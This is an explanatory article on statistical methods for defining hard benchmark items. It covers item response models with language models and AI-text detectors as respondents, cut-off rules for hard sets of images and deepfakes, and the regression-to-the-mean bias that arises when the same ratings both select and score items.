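A difficult but correctly labelled question should have a ceiling near 1, since a strong enough respondent would get it right. If the label is wrong, stronger respondents should disagree with it more often. Land and Bikel took 114 language models' answers to 20,986 benchmark questions and fitted each question twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. They ranked the questions by how much better the zero ceiling explained the answers. Of the top 200, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements by combining the verdicts of several strong models, so the method may do less well on questions that strong models get wrong for the same reason.

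### Detectors as the respondents

The respondents can be classifiers as well as people or language models. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 14 detectors as respondents and 32,000 texts as items. Half of the texts were scientific abstracts, stories, news articles and customer reviews written by people. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half by continuing the first 30 words of each human text.

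Detectors work in different ways, so Zhao and colleagues gave each one five abilities instead of one. Each text has five discriminations and five difficulties to match. The formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(θ − β)))

where α, θ and β are lists of five numbers, and the dot means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the results.

That makes ten parameters for each text, estimated from only 14 right-or-wrong outcomes. Fourteen outcomes can form 16,384 patterns, about half the number of texts, so many texts must share a pattern, and the model cannot distinguish them. The estimates therefore rely heavily on statistical assumptions. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, different values of β can also produce exactly the same predictions, so a text's five difficulties mean little on their own.

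The study shows that detectors can work better on some types of text than others. A detector called Rank had an 88% chance of giving a generated scientific abstract a more suspicious score than a human-written one. That chance fell to 56% for news articles and 51% for customer reviews, which is close to guessing. A text's difficulty therefore depends heavily on which detectors are in the panel.

The estimated parameters also differed more between human and generated texts than between subjects or text lengths. Some of this probably comes from detectors that tend to give the same answer. RoBERTa-Large had an accuracy of 50.5% and an F1 score of 0.665. (F1 combines the share of generated texts that a detector identifies with the share of its "generated" labels that are correct.) These figures imply that it labelled about 98% of all texts as generated, so nearly every human text would count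 as "hard" for it and nearly every generated text as "easy".

The ability estimates need similar care because the main ability dimension closely followed the F1 scores, and DetectGPT came last on it despite ranking third of the 14 detectors in accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also used the parameters to build a smaller test. They sorted the texts into 12 clusters and took 174 from each, which gave 2,088 texts, or 6.5% of the total. They chose texts to represent each cluster, so the subset is not a set of hard cases. The detectors' relative accuracies were similar on the subset and the full set, although several detectors scored higher on the subset. The researchers have not yet tried it on detectors outside the original 14.

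A follow-up paper, *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of parameters to combine the verdicts of several detectors. Compared with using the detector Fast-DetectGPT alone, this raised the chance of ranking a generated text above a human one from 60% to 66% on the original 32,000 texts, but lowered it from 92% to 89% on texts from a different source. This suggests that the parameters contain useful information about the original benchmark but do not carry over well to new material.

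### People and models on one scale

If people and programs answer some of the same items, an item response model can place both on one scale. In *AUDITA*, Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,690 questions about audio clips, many of them trivia, such as who composed a piece of music. They recruited 87 people from trivia communities. For each question, people first typed an answer and then chose from four options.

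People answered 32% of the typed questions and 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The 18 models averaged 9% and 16%, respectively. In the two-parameter model, people had an average ability of about 0.05 on the typed questions, compared with −2.91 for the models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an ability of −1.66.

People were probably much better at these questions than the models in the study, but the shared scale is less reliable than it looks. The participants gave only 1,517 answers in total, so at least 84% of the questions have no human answer, and the difficulty estimates for those questions come entirely from the models. The participants also chose the category they felt most comfortable with, whereas the models had to answer every question. The paper gives two figures for people's multiple-choice accuracy on environmental sounds, 87% and 36%.

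An item response model can correct for people answering different questions, but only if each question is equally hard for people and models of the same ability. Testing specialists call a violation of this condition differential item functioning, and it seems likely here. In one of the examples, a model could identify a Joni Mitchell song from a transcript of the lyrics but not from the recording. A human listener might recognise her voice without catching a word, so no single difficulty value would describe that question for both.

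The models' multiple-choice score also needs explaining, because guessing would give 25%. Kabir and colleagues attribute the low score to wrong options that were very similar to the right one. That may be part of the reason, but the models scored only 1.3% when they were given the question and options without audio. Guessing would give about 25% there too, so most of those responses probably contained no valid choice. If the same happened with audio, some questions look harder for models than they are.

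The discrimination estimates can still help find poor questions. Kabir and colleagues give an example from an older dataset, in which the question "What animal is making the sound?" accompanies a clip where both a bird and a dog can be heard. Ambiguous questions like this tend to have low discrimination, because knowing more about animals doesn't help anyone guess which one is meant.

### When machines can stand in for people

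Collecting answers from programs is much cheaper than paying a large panel, so researchers would like to use how hard an item is for machines to estimate how hard it is for people. The 2019 study by Lalor and colleagues is a good test of this because they compared large panels, 1,000 crowd workers and 1,000 small neural networks, on each of two language tasks. They gave some networks less training data or deliberately wrong labels so that the networks would vary in ability.

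When the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, the rank correlation between human and machine difficulty was 0.41 for a simpler type of network and 0.50 for a more complex one. For judging film reviews, it was 0.33 and 0.39. Scores from two halves of the human panel had correlations of 0.99, so noise in the human scores doesn't explain why the correlations with machine difficulty were lower.

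A correlation of 0.5 between machine and human difficulty is not enough to build a hard set. If both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve, only about half of the items in the quarter that is hardest for machines would also be in the quarter that is hardest for people, compared with a quarter of items chosen at random.

Some items were easy for people but hard for the networks, or the reverse. People could tell that a film review was positive from the phrase "Anthony. Hopkins." at the end, but the review was one of the harder items for the networks. The easiest sentence pair for the simpler networks was one of the hardest for people. One sentence described two dogs playing in snow and the other a cat sleeping on a floor. The official answer was that the sentences contradicted each other, but many people reasonably answered that both could be true.

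Lalor and colleagues expected more sophisticated models to agree better with people, but later results have not shown a clear improvement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports correlations with human difficulty of at most 0.33 and 0.39 on two medical exams, and the largest models did not always predict difficulty best. The probability that a model gave to the right option predicted human difficulty better than whether its answer was right. This makes sense because a strong model may get nearly every question right but still give some of the right answers a lower probability.

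Other comparisons vary more, partly because they measure human difficulty in different ways. In *RIDE* (2025), people's difficulty ratings for mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.52 with models' accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated harder. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores on 19 tasks, but this is weak evidence about single items within a task. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no relation on most datasets. However, its human measures included question length and the number of reasoning steps, which may be poor guides to what people find hard.

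Machine difficulty is the right measure when the question is about machines, such as which texts detectors tend to miss. It is also a reasonable way to sort a large pool before recruiting raters, because choosing items by a measure that correlates with human difficulty at even 0.4 is better than choosing at random. But a researcher who wants to call items hard for people should have people from the relevant group judge at least a random sample, and report how well the human and machine rankings agree. They should repeat the check for each new subject or set of models.

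## Choosing the cut-off

Once every item has a score, the researcher has to decide how low a score must be for the item to count as hard. Studies use several rules for this, and the table applies five of them to the ten-image example.

| Rule | Hard images | Raters' accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the sample's own mean (62%) | D, E, H, I, J | 36% | 80% |
| Most raters wrong | E, H, I, J | 30% | 75% |
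| At or below chance (50%) | E, H, I, J | 30% | 75% |
| At most 25% right | I, J | 20% | 50% |
| Hardest tenth | I or J | 20% | 0% or 100% |

The detector gave the same ten answers throughout, but its accuracy on "hard" images varied widely depending on the rule used to define them. The last row is the worst because I and J tie for hardest, so the result depends on which one the researcher picks. Results vary less with thousands of items, but the rules still select different items and rest on different assumptions.

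### The rules in use

The "most raters wrong" rule selects the items that a majority vote of the panel would get wrong. With two options, it differs from "at or below chance" only when exactly half the raters are right. With more options, the two rules can differ a lot. If 35% of raters choose the right answer out of four, most of them are wrong, but 35% is still above the 25% expected from guessing, so some raters probably knew something.

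Other researchers use a fixed share of correct answers as the cut-off. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) showed people an image and a classifier's label for it, usually with example images to explain the label, and asked whether the label was correct. To find out what people struggled with, they selected images with a mean accuracy of 25% or less. For a second set, which contained only birds, they selected images with a mean accuracy below 25%.

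On average, almost three people saw each combination of image and explanation, so in practice both versions of the rule mean that all three were wrong. That can easily happen by chance. People were right about 65% of the time on the bird images. If that were the true rate for every bird image, all three raters would still be wrong on about 26 of the 600 images (4%) tested with each type of explanation.

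The rule also applies to each combination of image and explanation type, rather than to the image alone. The classifiers mislabelled one photograph of a Sayornis, a small flycatcher, as a different species. All three people who saw one type of explanation rejected the label, and all four who saw another type accepted it. The photograph was therefore easy with the first type of explanation and hard with the second.

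Researchers who cut at the sample's own mean or median don't have to decide what counts as a low score, but they will label some items "hard" in any set. If the averages run from 85% to 100%, the items near 85% are labelled hard. Altman and Royston (2006) point out in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that a median split also puts the cut-off in a different place in each study, which makes the results difficult to compare.

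Taking the hardest tenth has the same drawback, but it fixes the size of the hard set. In *Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time*, Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) used cut-offs of this type for programs that locate objects in images. They measured difficulty by the programs' errors rather than by human ratings, and set the cut-off so that 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the images were hard. They then averaged their results over the four cut-offs. This avoids relying on a single cut-off, but reporting the four results separately would be more informative, because an average hides any differences between them.

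Ayers and colleagues also found that the ranking of images varied widely with the type of error they counted. An image in which a program misses ten distant birds is hard if every error counts equally, but easier if errors on large objects count for more. Some rules combine two scores. *MIRROR*, for example, counts a generated image as hard if people rate it as realistic or take unusually long to judge it.

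### Undetectable and misleading items

On a two-way choice, average accuracies of 50% and 20% mean different things, although most rules count both as hard. At 50%, people may have no usable signal and be guessing. An average of 20% means that four in five people chose the wrong answer, so something is misleading them. For example, a generated portrait might have the slightly uneven skin that people associate with real photographs.

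The difference matters when several people judge an item together. If each of five people has a 50% chance of being right, their majority vote also has a 50% chance. If each has a 20% chance, the majority is right only 6% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. The remedies also differ. Training might teach people to distrust a misleading cue, but if an image contains no usable signal, people need other evidence, such as a record of where the file came from.

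Distinguishing misleading items from undetectable ones takes a fair number of raters. If five people guess, there is a 19% chance that at most one of them will be right, so image J's average of 20% is weak evidence that anything misled the raters. With 20 people, the chance of an average of 20% or less falls to 0.6%. Even then, a set of 1,000 undetectable items would contain about six that look misleading.

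More answers per image make the evidence stronger. Each image in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* received about 39 answers. If everyone were guessing, only about one image in 600 would get 10 or fewer right answers out of 39, so a score that low would be good evidence that an image misleads people. An overall accuracy close to chance doesn't show whether any images mislead people, because it may be the average of misleading images and easy ones.

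An average below 50% can also come from raters who lean towards one answer. In the ten-image example, raters answered "authentic" 60% of the time. If they guessed at that rate without any information about the image, they would be right about 60% of the authentic images and 40% of the generated ones. Image H is generated and has an average of 40%, as expected for an undetectable image. To call a generated image misleading, the researcher should show that its average is below the same raters' overall share of "generated" answers, not just below 50%.

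### A deepfake study that cut at the mean

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, September 2026) is a good example of how much a cut-off can affect later comparisons. Each of the 24 participants watched 104 short, silent clips. Half were genuine, and the other half were mostly deepfakes, in which software had put one person's face on another, along with some genuine clips of look-alikes. After each clip, participants said whether it showed the person they had been introduced to beforehand, such as Barack Obama. The researchers never asked whether a clip was real or fake. They counted "yes" as accepting the clip as authentic, so "yes" to a deepfake was an error.

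In a subset of celebrity clips that the researchers collected from YouTube, participants correctly identified 46.29% of the fakes on average. The researchers classed a fake as difficult if participants identified it less often than this, and as easy otherwise.

The two decimal places make the cut-off look more precise than it is. If all 24 participants judged a clip, 11 correct answers give an average of 45.8% and 12 give 50%. One person's answer can therefore decide whether a clip counts as difficult, and any cut-off between those two values would produce the same groups. A clip with 11 correct answers could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 28% to 65%.

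Which clips are used to calculate the mean matters more. Participants were right 73.32% of the time over all the clips that the study counted as fake. A clip that 60% of them judged correctly is easy with a cut-off of 46.29% but would be difficult with a cut-off of 73.32%.

Arisoy and colleagues then compared the groups and reported an accuracy of 54.17% for difficult clips and 81.71% for easy ones. Since they had sorted the fakes by accuracy, the difficult ones were bound to score lower, and the size of the gap mostly reflects where they set the cut-off. The 54.17% presumably also includes some genuine clips, because every difficult fake scored below 46.29%.

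The comparison of response times is more informative, because the researchers didn't sort the clips by time. Participants took 13.7 seconds on difficult clips and 10.0 seconds on easy ones. Some of this gap follows from the sorting, because wrong answers took longer than right ones across the study (11.7 seconds against 9.3) and the difficult group has more wrong answers. But given the two groups' accuracies, this would produce a gap of only about 0.6 seconds, so most of the 3.7 seconds must have another cause.

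Hesitation over convincing fakes is a plausible cause, but the clips may have differed in other ways. Arisoy and colleagues acknowledge that the YouTube clips showed exceptionally famous people and did not come from a controlled process. A generator may have had more footage of these people to learn from, so the effect of fame is hard to separate from the effect of the fake's quality. The researchers did not measure each clip's technical quality.

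The same problem affects one of the study's most striking figures, an accuracy of 23.15% on difficult fakes of familiar people. Participants were more likely to say "yes" to familiar faces in general. They rejected about 10% of the genuine clips of familiar people, but 28% of those of people they had just been introduced to. This tendency lowers the scores of familiar fakes and pushes some of them below the cut-off, regardless of how good the fakes are.

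The study therefore shows that some clips fooled most of its participants and that people took longer over them. It can't show why these clips are harder or by how much. Measuring how much harder they are would require new raters.

### Items on the wrong side of the line

With few raters per item, sampling error puts many items on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose there are 1,000 items. On 800 of them, 75% of all possible raters would be right, and on the other 200, which are truly hard, 35% would be. The researcher flags an item as hard if most of its raters are wrong.

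With five raters, an item goes into the hard set if at most two are right. An item with a true rate of 75% has a 10.4% chance of this, so the hard set includes about 83 of the 800 easier items. An item with a true rate of 35% has a 76.5% chance, so the set also includes about 153 of the 200 truly hard items.

| | 5 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged as hard | 236 | 179 |
| Flagged wrongly | 83 | 3 |
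| Truly hard items missed | 47 | 24 |

With five raters, more than a third of the items in the "hard" set are ones that three quarters of people can handle. The rule classifies about 90% of the easier items correctly, but they outnumber the hard ones four to one, so the remaining 10% make up a large share of the set. The problem gets worse when hard items are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 items were truly hard, five raters would flag about 117 items, and only 15 of those would be hard.

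A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more hard items. If the researcher with five raters flags only items that at most one rater judged correctly, the hard set shrinks to about 98 items, close to the hardest tenth. Only 12 or 13 of those are wrongly flagged, but the researcher misses about 114 of the 200 hard items.

With 20 raters, most of the remaining errors come from ties. Of the 24 missed items, 14 had exactly ten correct answers, so the rule "most raters wrong" does not include them. The rule "at or below chance" would count them as hard, which would reduce the misses to 11 but raise the number of wrongly flagged items from 3 to 11. Because the two rules sound almost identical, a paper should say how it treated ties.

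The example's items are also easier to sort than most real data, because none has a true rate near 50%. An item with a true rate of 48% would count as hard with 57% of possible 21-person panels, and one with a true rate of 52% would count as hard with 43%. No affordable panel is large enough to sort such items reliably. For most purposes this matters little, because the items are almost equally difficult.

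### What two groups leave out

Statisticians have long criticised dichotomising, or turning a continuous score into two groups. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the problem with four people at different points on a scale, and the same problem arises with items. If four items have averages of 10%, 45%, 55% and 90%, a cut at 50% treats the first two as equally hard and the last two as equally easy, although the two middle items are much closer to each other than either is to the other item in its group.

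This loss of detail makes real relationships harder to find. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a detector is less confident about items that people find hard. If both scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, splitting the human score into two groups reduces the correlation to

r′ = r × h / √(pq)

where p is the share of items on the hard side, q is the share on the easy side, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. The table shows the effect on a correlation of 0.40. The last column gives the shared variance (the square of the correlation) as a percentage of its original value.

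| Share of items called hard | Correlation after the split | Shared variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 34% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 22% |

Splitting the ratings in the middle reduces statistical power about as much as throwing away a third of the data. In an example from MacCallum and colleagues, a split lowered the chance of detecting a real correlation of 0.40 with 50 people from 84% to 63%. Without the split, 32 people would have been enough for a 63% chance. Hard sets usually contain far fewer than half the items, so separating them from the rest loses more power. Comparing the hardest tenth with everything else keeps only about a third of the shared variance.

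Splitting the data can also make a relationship look stronger by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.10, and the correlation rose after a median split in 41% of them. With 300 people and a true correlation of 0.30, this happened in only 4% of samples. A clearer result after splitting the items into hard and easy is therefore not a good argument for the split in a small study.

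Splitting scores into two groups also hides the shape of a relationship. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, gave 612 people a health literacy test scored from 0 to 9 and measured how accurately they read food labels. The full scores explained 8.8% of the variation in label-reading accuracy. When the researchers split the scores into "low" (6 or less) and "high", they explained 2.0%.

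The formula above predicts a drop to only about 5%. The rest of the drop probably occurred because the relationship in these data is curved. Label reading improved with health literacy among people with low scores, but the improvement levelled off at a score of about 6. The split therefore put nearly all of the improvement inside the "low" group, where comparing the two groups could not show it.

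The same could happen with detectors. Suppose a detector is right about 90% of the time on items with a human average of 20% or higher, and performs at chance below that. A cut-off of 50% would group items from both sides of that drop, so the detector would seem mildly weak on hard items in general. A developer would want to know that the weakness is confined to items below 20%.

Some researchers defend a split on the grounds that there really are two kinds of item. MacCallum and colleagues reply that this needs to be tested rather than assumed, and that statistical methods exist for doing so. A chart of the item averages can hide the two kinds if there are few raters. The 1,000 items in the example come in two kinds, but with five raters the chart would have a single peak, at four right out of five. With 20 raters, it would have two peaks, at 7 and 15 right, and a cut between them would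 be reasonable. When the averages form one broad hump even with many raters, any cut-off is a matter of convenience.

### Safer ways to use a cut-off

The simplest precaution is to choose the cut-off before looking at the results. In medical research, where scientists often group patients by the level of a substance in their blood, Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, called this the key point about any sensible method of grouping. Researchers may otherwise try several cut-offs and report the one with the most impressive result. Altman and Royston say that nobody should ever do this, because it exaggerates the difference between the groups and makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In the ten-image example, someone who wanted the detector to look good could choose the sample mean and report 80%, while a critic could choose the 25% rule and report 50%.

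Researchers can choose a cut-off rule in advance without knowing the exact value it will produce. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says that a split at the median or another percentile chosen beforehand does not introduce bias. For hard sets, this applies to the detector's score but not to the raters' score. The raters' answers decided which items were hard, so the gap between people and detector will still be inflated.

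It's also better to show the results over the whole range of item averages. A researcher can plot the detector's accuracy against the share of people who were right, fit a smooth curve, and mark the number of items along the axis. Readers can then apply whatever cut-off they prefer and see whether the detector gets worse gradually or suddenly. *Reporting of prognostic markers* gives similar advice for medical studies and recommends making the exact individual values available so others can redo the analysis with a different cut-off.

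Noise in the averages still flattens the curve in such a plot. With a reliability of 0.59, as in the ten-image example, a correlation with the item averages would be only about 77% of the correlation with the true rates. Using more raters per item would reduce this noise, but changing the cut-off would not.

If a plot isn't practical, the researcher can report several cut-offs, such as the hardest 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. A conclusion that holds at all four is much more convincing than one that holds at only one. Altman also notes that many statisticians prefer three or more groups to two, because three can reveal a curved relationship. But results for the smallest groups need careful reading. The hardest 5% of 200 items is only ten items, so one more error by the detector lowers its accuracy by ten percentage points.

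The researcher could also leave items near the line undecided. In the example of 1,000 items with 20 raters, the researcher could call an item hard if at most 7 raters are right, easy if at least 13 are, and undecided otherwise. The hard group would then have about 120 items, almost all of them truly hard, and the easy group would contain only about one hard item. About 160 items would be undecided, roughly half of them truly hard.

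The researcher could then show only those 160 items to 20 new raters and apply "most raters wrong" to the new answers. This would take 3,200 more ratings, compared with 20,000 for the whole set. The final hard set would have about 190 items. It would wrongly include less than one item on average and miss about 11 hard items, compared with 3 and 24 after a single round.

Some detectors have a similar option. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes one that leaves an image unclassified when the detector's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

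If a researcher drops the items in an undecided zone and compares only the two ends, the difference will be larger than the one between all the items above and below a single cut-off. This exaggerates how much difficulty matters in the full set. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) also warn that researchers who keep only the extremes often treat everyone within each extreme as alike. Researchers who leave items out should report how many they dropped and how people and the detector did on them.

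### When a cut-off is necessary

These objections apply mainly to analysis. *REMARK* accepts that decisions require categories even though statistical analysis does not. A doctor has to decide whom to treat for high blood pressure, and someone building a test set has to decide which items to include. Each item takes time and money, and a difficult test with 200 well-chosen items may be more useful than a list of 10,000 scored items.

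A review queue also needs a cut-off, because people can check only some of what a program produces. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a queue that based the cut-off on the classifier's confidence instead of a human score. If the confidence reached the cut-off, the classifier's label stood. Otherwise, a person judged whether the label was right. They chose the cut-off on a small subset of the images and tested it on the rest, which is good practice. They also reported accuracy for every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

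For a standard classifier on the everyday images, the researchers' main result was 88.63%, which matches a cut-off of 0.45. The full table has a higher figure, 90.35%, at 0.65. Picking the best cut-off after seeing the test results would have raised their main result by almost two points without improving anything.

Between cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.90 in the table, the combined accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 90.4%, but the share of images that people had to check rose from 9% to 42%. In a case like this, the number of available reviewers is a better basis for choosing a cut-off than a small difference in accuracy.

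## Why people score too low on items chosen by their own mistakes

Using the same ratings to select the hard items and to measure how well people do on them makes people look worse than they are. Researchers may reuse the ratings because they already include judgements of every hard item. With a small panel, the error can easily exceed 20 percentage points, and it makes any classifier in the comparison look better.

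### A thousand equally difficult items

The error is easiest to see when all items are equally hard. Suppose that 70% of all possible raters would judge each of 1,000 items correctly. Five raters judge each item, and the researcher counts an item as hard if most of its raters are wrong. A classifier labels 80% of the items correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors.

By chance alone, 16.3% of the items will get at most two right answers from the five raters. The researcher therefore finds about 163 "hard" items, most with exactly two right answers.

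| | 163 "hard" items | Other 837 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 36% | 77% | 70% |
| Fresh raters | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Classifier | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Compared with the original raters, the classifier seems to lead by 44 points on the hard items and by only 3 on the rest. Its real lead is 10 points on both. The researcher could easily conclude that the classifier helps most where people struggle, even though people find all the items equally difficult.

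An item's average is its true rate plus or minus some luck. Over all 1,000 items, good and bad luck cancel out, so the figure of 70% is correct. Among the 163 flagged items they don't cancel, because an item could only get into that group through bad luck. The luck of fresh raters played no part in choosing the items, so their average goes back up to 70%. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even though the items are the same and the new raters are no better than the old ones.

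With more raters, fewer items are affected, but the error on those items remains large. If 20 people judged each item, the researcher would flag only about 17 of the 1,000. The original raters would average 43% on them, still 27 points too low.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this kind of mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping", because researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. In their example, researchers measure how strongly neurons respond before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active and the active ones quieter, but noise alone could produce this pattern.

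Makin and Orban de Xivry add that selection is fine when the result would be statistically independent of the selection rule if there were no real effect. By this standard, the classifier's 80% is a sound measurement, but the raters' 36% and the 44-point gap are not.

### Items that really differ

In real data, some items are harder than others, so a low average partly reflects real difficulty. Suppose the true rates of the 1,000 items still average 70% but vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points, following a Beta(7,3) distribution (a standard curve for proportions). About 90 of the items are now truly hard, meaning that fewer than half of all possible raters would get them right. The table shows what happens if the researcher flags items that more than half of the raters got wrong.

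| Raters per item | Items flagged | Original raters' accuracy | Fresh raters' accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 203 | 33% | 58% | 25 points |
| 10 | 115 | 33% | 52% | 18 points |
| 20 | 107 | 38% | 49% | 11 points |

New raters score well below 70% on the flagged items, so these items are harder than average, but the original raters' scores exaggerate the difference. With five raters, chance errors by the original raters account for two thirds of the apparent drop from 70% to 33%.

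A researcher can predict the fresh raters' score from the reliability of the item averages (roughly, the correlation between two panels):

expected fresh score = m + R × (s − m)

Here m is the average over all items, s is the original raters' score on the hard set, and R is the reliability. Five raters give a reliability of 1/3 in this example, so the prediction is 70 + (33 − 70)/3, or about 58%. When all items are equally difficult, the reliability is zero and the expected score is m.

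In the ten-image example from the start, the raters averaged 62% overall and 30% on the four hard images, with a reliability of 0.59. New raters should therefore score about 43% on those four images, which would shrink the detector's lead from 45 points to about 32. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only ten images.

### The same problem in research on unconscious perception

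Psychologists have debated a very similar error in studies of unconscious perception, which try to show that people can be influenced by something they did not consciously perceive. A typical experiment includes an awareness test, such as identifying a picture shown very briefly, and an indirect measure, such as whether the picture speeds up a later response. The researchers keep only the participants who scored near chance on the awareness test and check whether the picture still affected them.

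The awareness score corresponds to the item average, and the indirect measure to the classifier's score. In both kinds of study, researchers select cases that score low on one measure and are impressed that the other measure stays high.

Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that this pattern can appear without any unconscious perception. He simulated 200 participants whose awareness scores and indirect effects both came from a single underlying quantity plus separate random errors. In this model, people with no awareness would on average show no indirect effect. Yet the participants with awareness scores of zero or less had an average indirect effect of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group. Most of them were aware, but random error had lowered their scores on the awareness test.

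In general, if a group is z standard deviations from the mean on one measure, its expected distance from the mean on another is r × z standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two measures. The formula for fresh raters is a version of this rule, with reliability as the correlation.

Shanks also tested the idea on real data. In an earlier experiment, 40 people had tried to say which quarter of a screen contained a hidden target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the first half of the test, 14 people scored at or below that level. If they had known nothing, they should have stayed there. In the second half, nine of them improved, two got worse and three stayed the same, and their average rose by 8 percentage points.

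The same thing happened in reverse. People with low scores in the second half had scored about 10 points higher in the first. Practice could explain an improvement in the second half, but it can't raise an earlier score, so this is good evidence for regression to the mean.

The case is less clear for a well-known study by Sklar and colleagues, which reported that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. Of its 42 participants, 34 scored above chance on the awareness test, and the researchers excluded 25 people before looking for an unconscious effect. Shanks calculated that regression to the mean could account for the effect in those who remained, but his predicted value was only just inside the 95% confidence interval. Regression alone would also make the effect slightly smaller in the selected group, but it was slightly larger (15 milliseconds, against 11 for everyone). That difference could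 be due to chance in such a small study. The result leaves open whether people can do arithmetic unconsciously.

Shanks prefers that researchers avoid this kind of selection, for example by making the stimulus hard enough that the whole group scores at chance. If they do select participants this way, he recommends using two independent awareness scores, one to choose the participants and one to measure their awareness. The two scores can come from the odd and even trials of a single test.

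In *Progressing, not regressing*, Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023) accept the criticism but argue that avoiding selection is often impractical. People differ widely in what they can see, so a picture that is invisible to one person may be obvious to another. Adjusting the picture for each person introduces other differences, and people may get better at seeing it with practice.

They propose a correction that estimates how large an effect misclassified participants could produce by themselves:

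1. Check whether more of the selected participants scored above chance than below it. Truly unaware people should fall equally on both sides, so an excess above chance suggests that some were aware. If there is an excess, set a stricter limit.
2. Treat everybody below this limit as unaware, and shuffle their data so that any effect averages zero. Leave the other participants' effects as they are.
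3. Give every participant a new simulated awareness score based on their observed accuracy and the number of trials. Then apply the original selection rule and calculate the effect in the selected group.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and accept the real result only if it is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

When Yaron and colleagues applied the method to published data, two of five reported effects survived. In their simulations, its false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, whereas the rate for Shanks's split test reached 76% in one condition. The split test did badly when even slight awareness caused a strong effect, because a slightly aware group could pass as unaware. But the new method also misses real effects. Even when every simulated participant was unaware and had 200 trials, it detected a small real effect only about 70% of the time.

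Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, say that researchers should stop selecting in this way altogether. They were responding to recommendations by a group of 32 researchers that, in their view, condoned the practice. Their first objection is that correcting for regression to the mean defeats the purpose of the selection, because the researcher wanted cases with zero awareness and the correction moves the estimate away from zero.

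The researchers mainly object to studies that select single trials by how visible people said the stimulus was. Sensitivity, or how well someone can tell two stimuli apart, is a property of all the trials in a condition. Even a person with good sensitivity will have some trials on which the evidence happens to be balanced, and will give those a low visibility rating. Selecting these trials doesn't turn them into a condition in which the person can't see the difference. In the researchers' own data, people were right on 59.0% of the trials with the lowest rating, compared with 68.8% of all trials.

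This objection is strong for repeated trials with the same stimulus, but it applies less well to hard sets. If most of one panel misjudged an image, researchers can show it to a second panel, and if most of that panel misjudges it too, the difficulty is real. People also don't have to score exactly at chance for a set to be hard. If a correction raises their score from 33% to 58%, the items are still harder than average, and the researcher has to make a more modest claim. The weakness that Yaron and colleagues found in the split test also applies less well here, because it arises when researchers use the second score to show that people know nothing, rather than to estimate how much they know.

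Schmidt and colleagues recommend varying visibility experimentally instead of sorting trials afterwards. Researchers who study generated media could similarly show the same images at several sizes or for different lengths of time. They would then know what made the judgements harder, which they can't learn from a low item average.

### Four ways to get a fair human score

If the researcher has already collected all the ratings, the simplest remedy is to choose the items with one half of the raters and measure accuracy with the other:

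1. Randomly divide each item's raters into two halves, A and B.
2. Apply the cut-off to A's answers only, and list the hard items.
3. Calculate B's accuracy on those items, along with the classifier's.
4. Swap the halves, so that B chooses the items and A provides the human score.
5. Average the two human scores, and average the classifier's two scores in the same way.

Swapping the halves uses everyone's answers. Repeating the procedure with many random splits makes the result depend less on who was in which half.

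Splitting the panel makes the choice of hard items less accurate, because only half the raters choose them. In the example with varied items and 20 raters, ten raters would choose the items and the other ten would score 52% on them. Fresh raters would score 49% on the items chosen by the full panel, so the split slightly understates how hard that set is. This 3-point error is much smaller than the 11-point error from using the original raters' score of 38%.

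The researcher can also leave out one rater at a time, scoring each person on the items that the other 19 found hard and then averaging the results. This gives about 50% in the example, because almost the whole panel helps choose the items each time. With only five raters, leaving one out is also better than splitting them into a group of two and a group of three.

The cleanest solution is to choose the hard items using all of the original panel's answers, then recruit new raters to judge only those items. In the example with five raters per item, the first round takes 5,000 judgements. Three new judgements on each of the 203 flagged items would add only 609, and would estimate the group's accuracy to within about four percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because each person would judge many items.

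Fresh raters should come from the same population as the original ones and have the same instructions and time limit. Otherwise, a change in score could reflect those differences rather than regression to the mean. Mixing the hard items with ordinary ones also helps, because raters who see mostly generated images may start answering "generated" every time.

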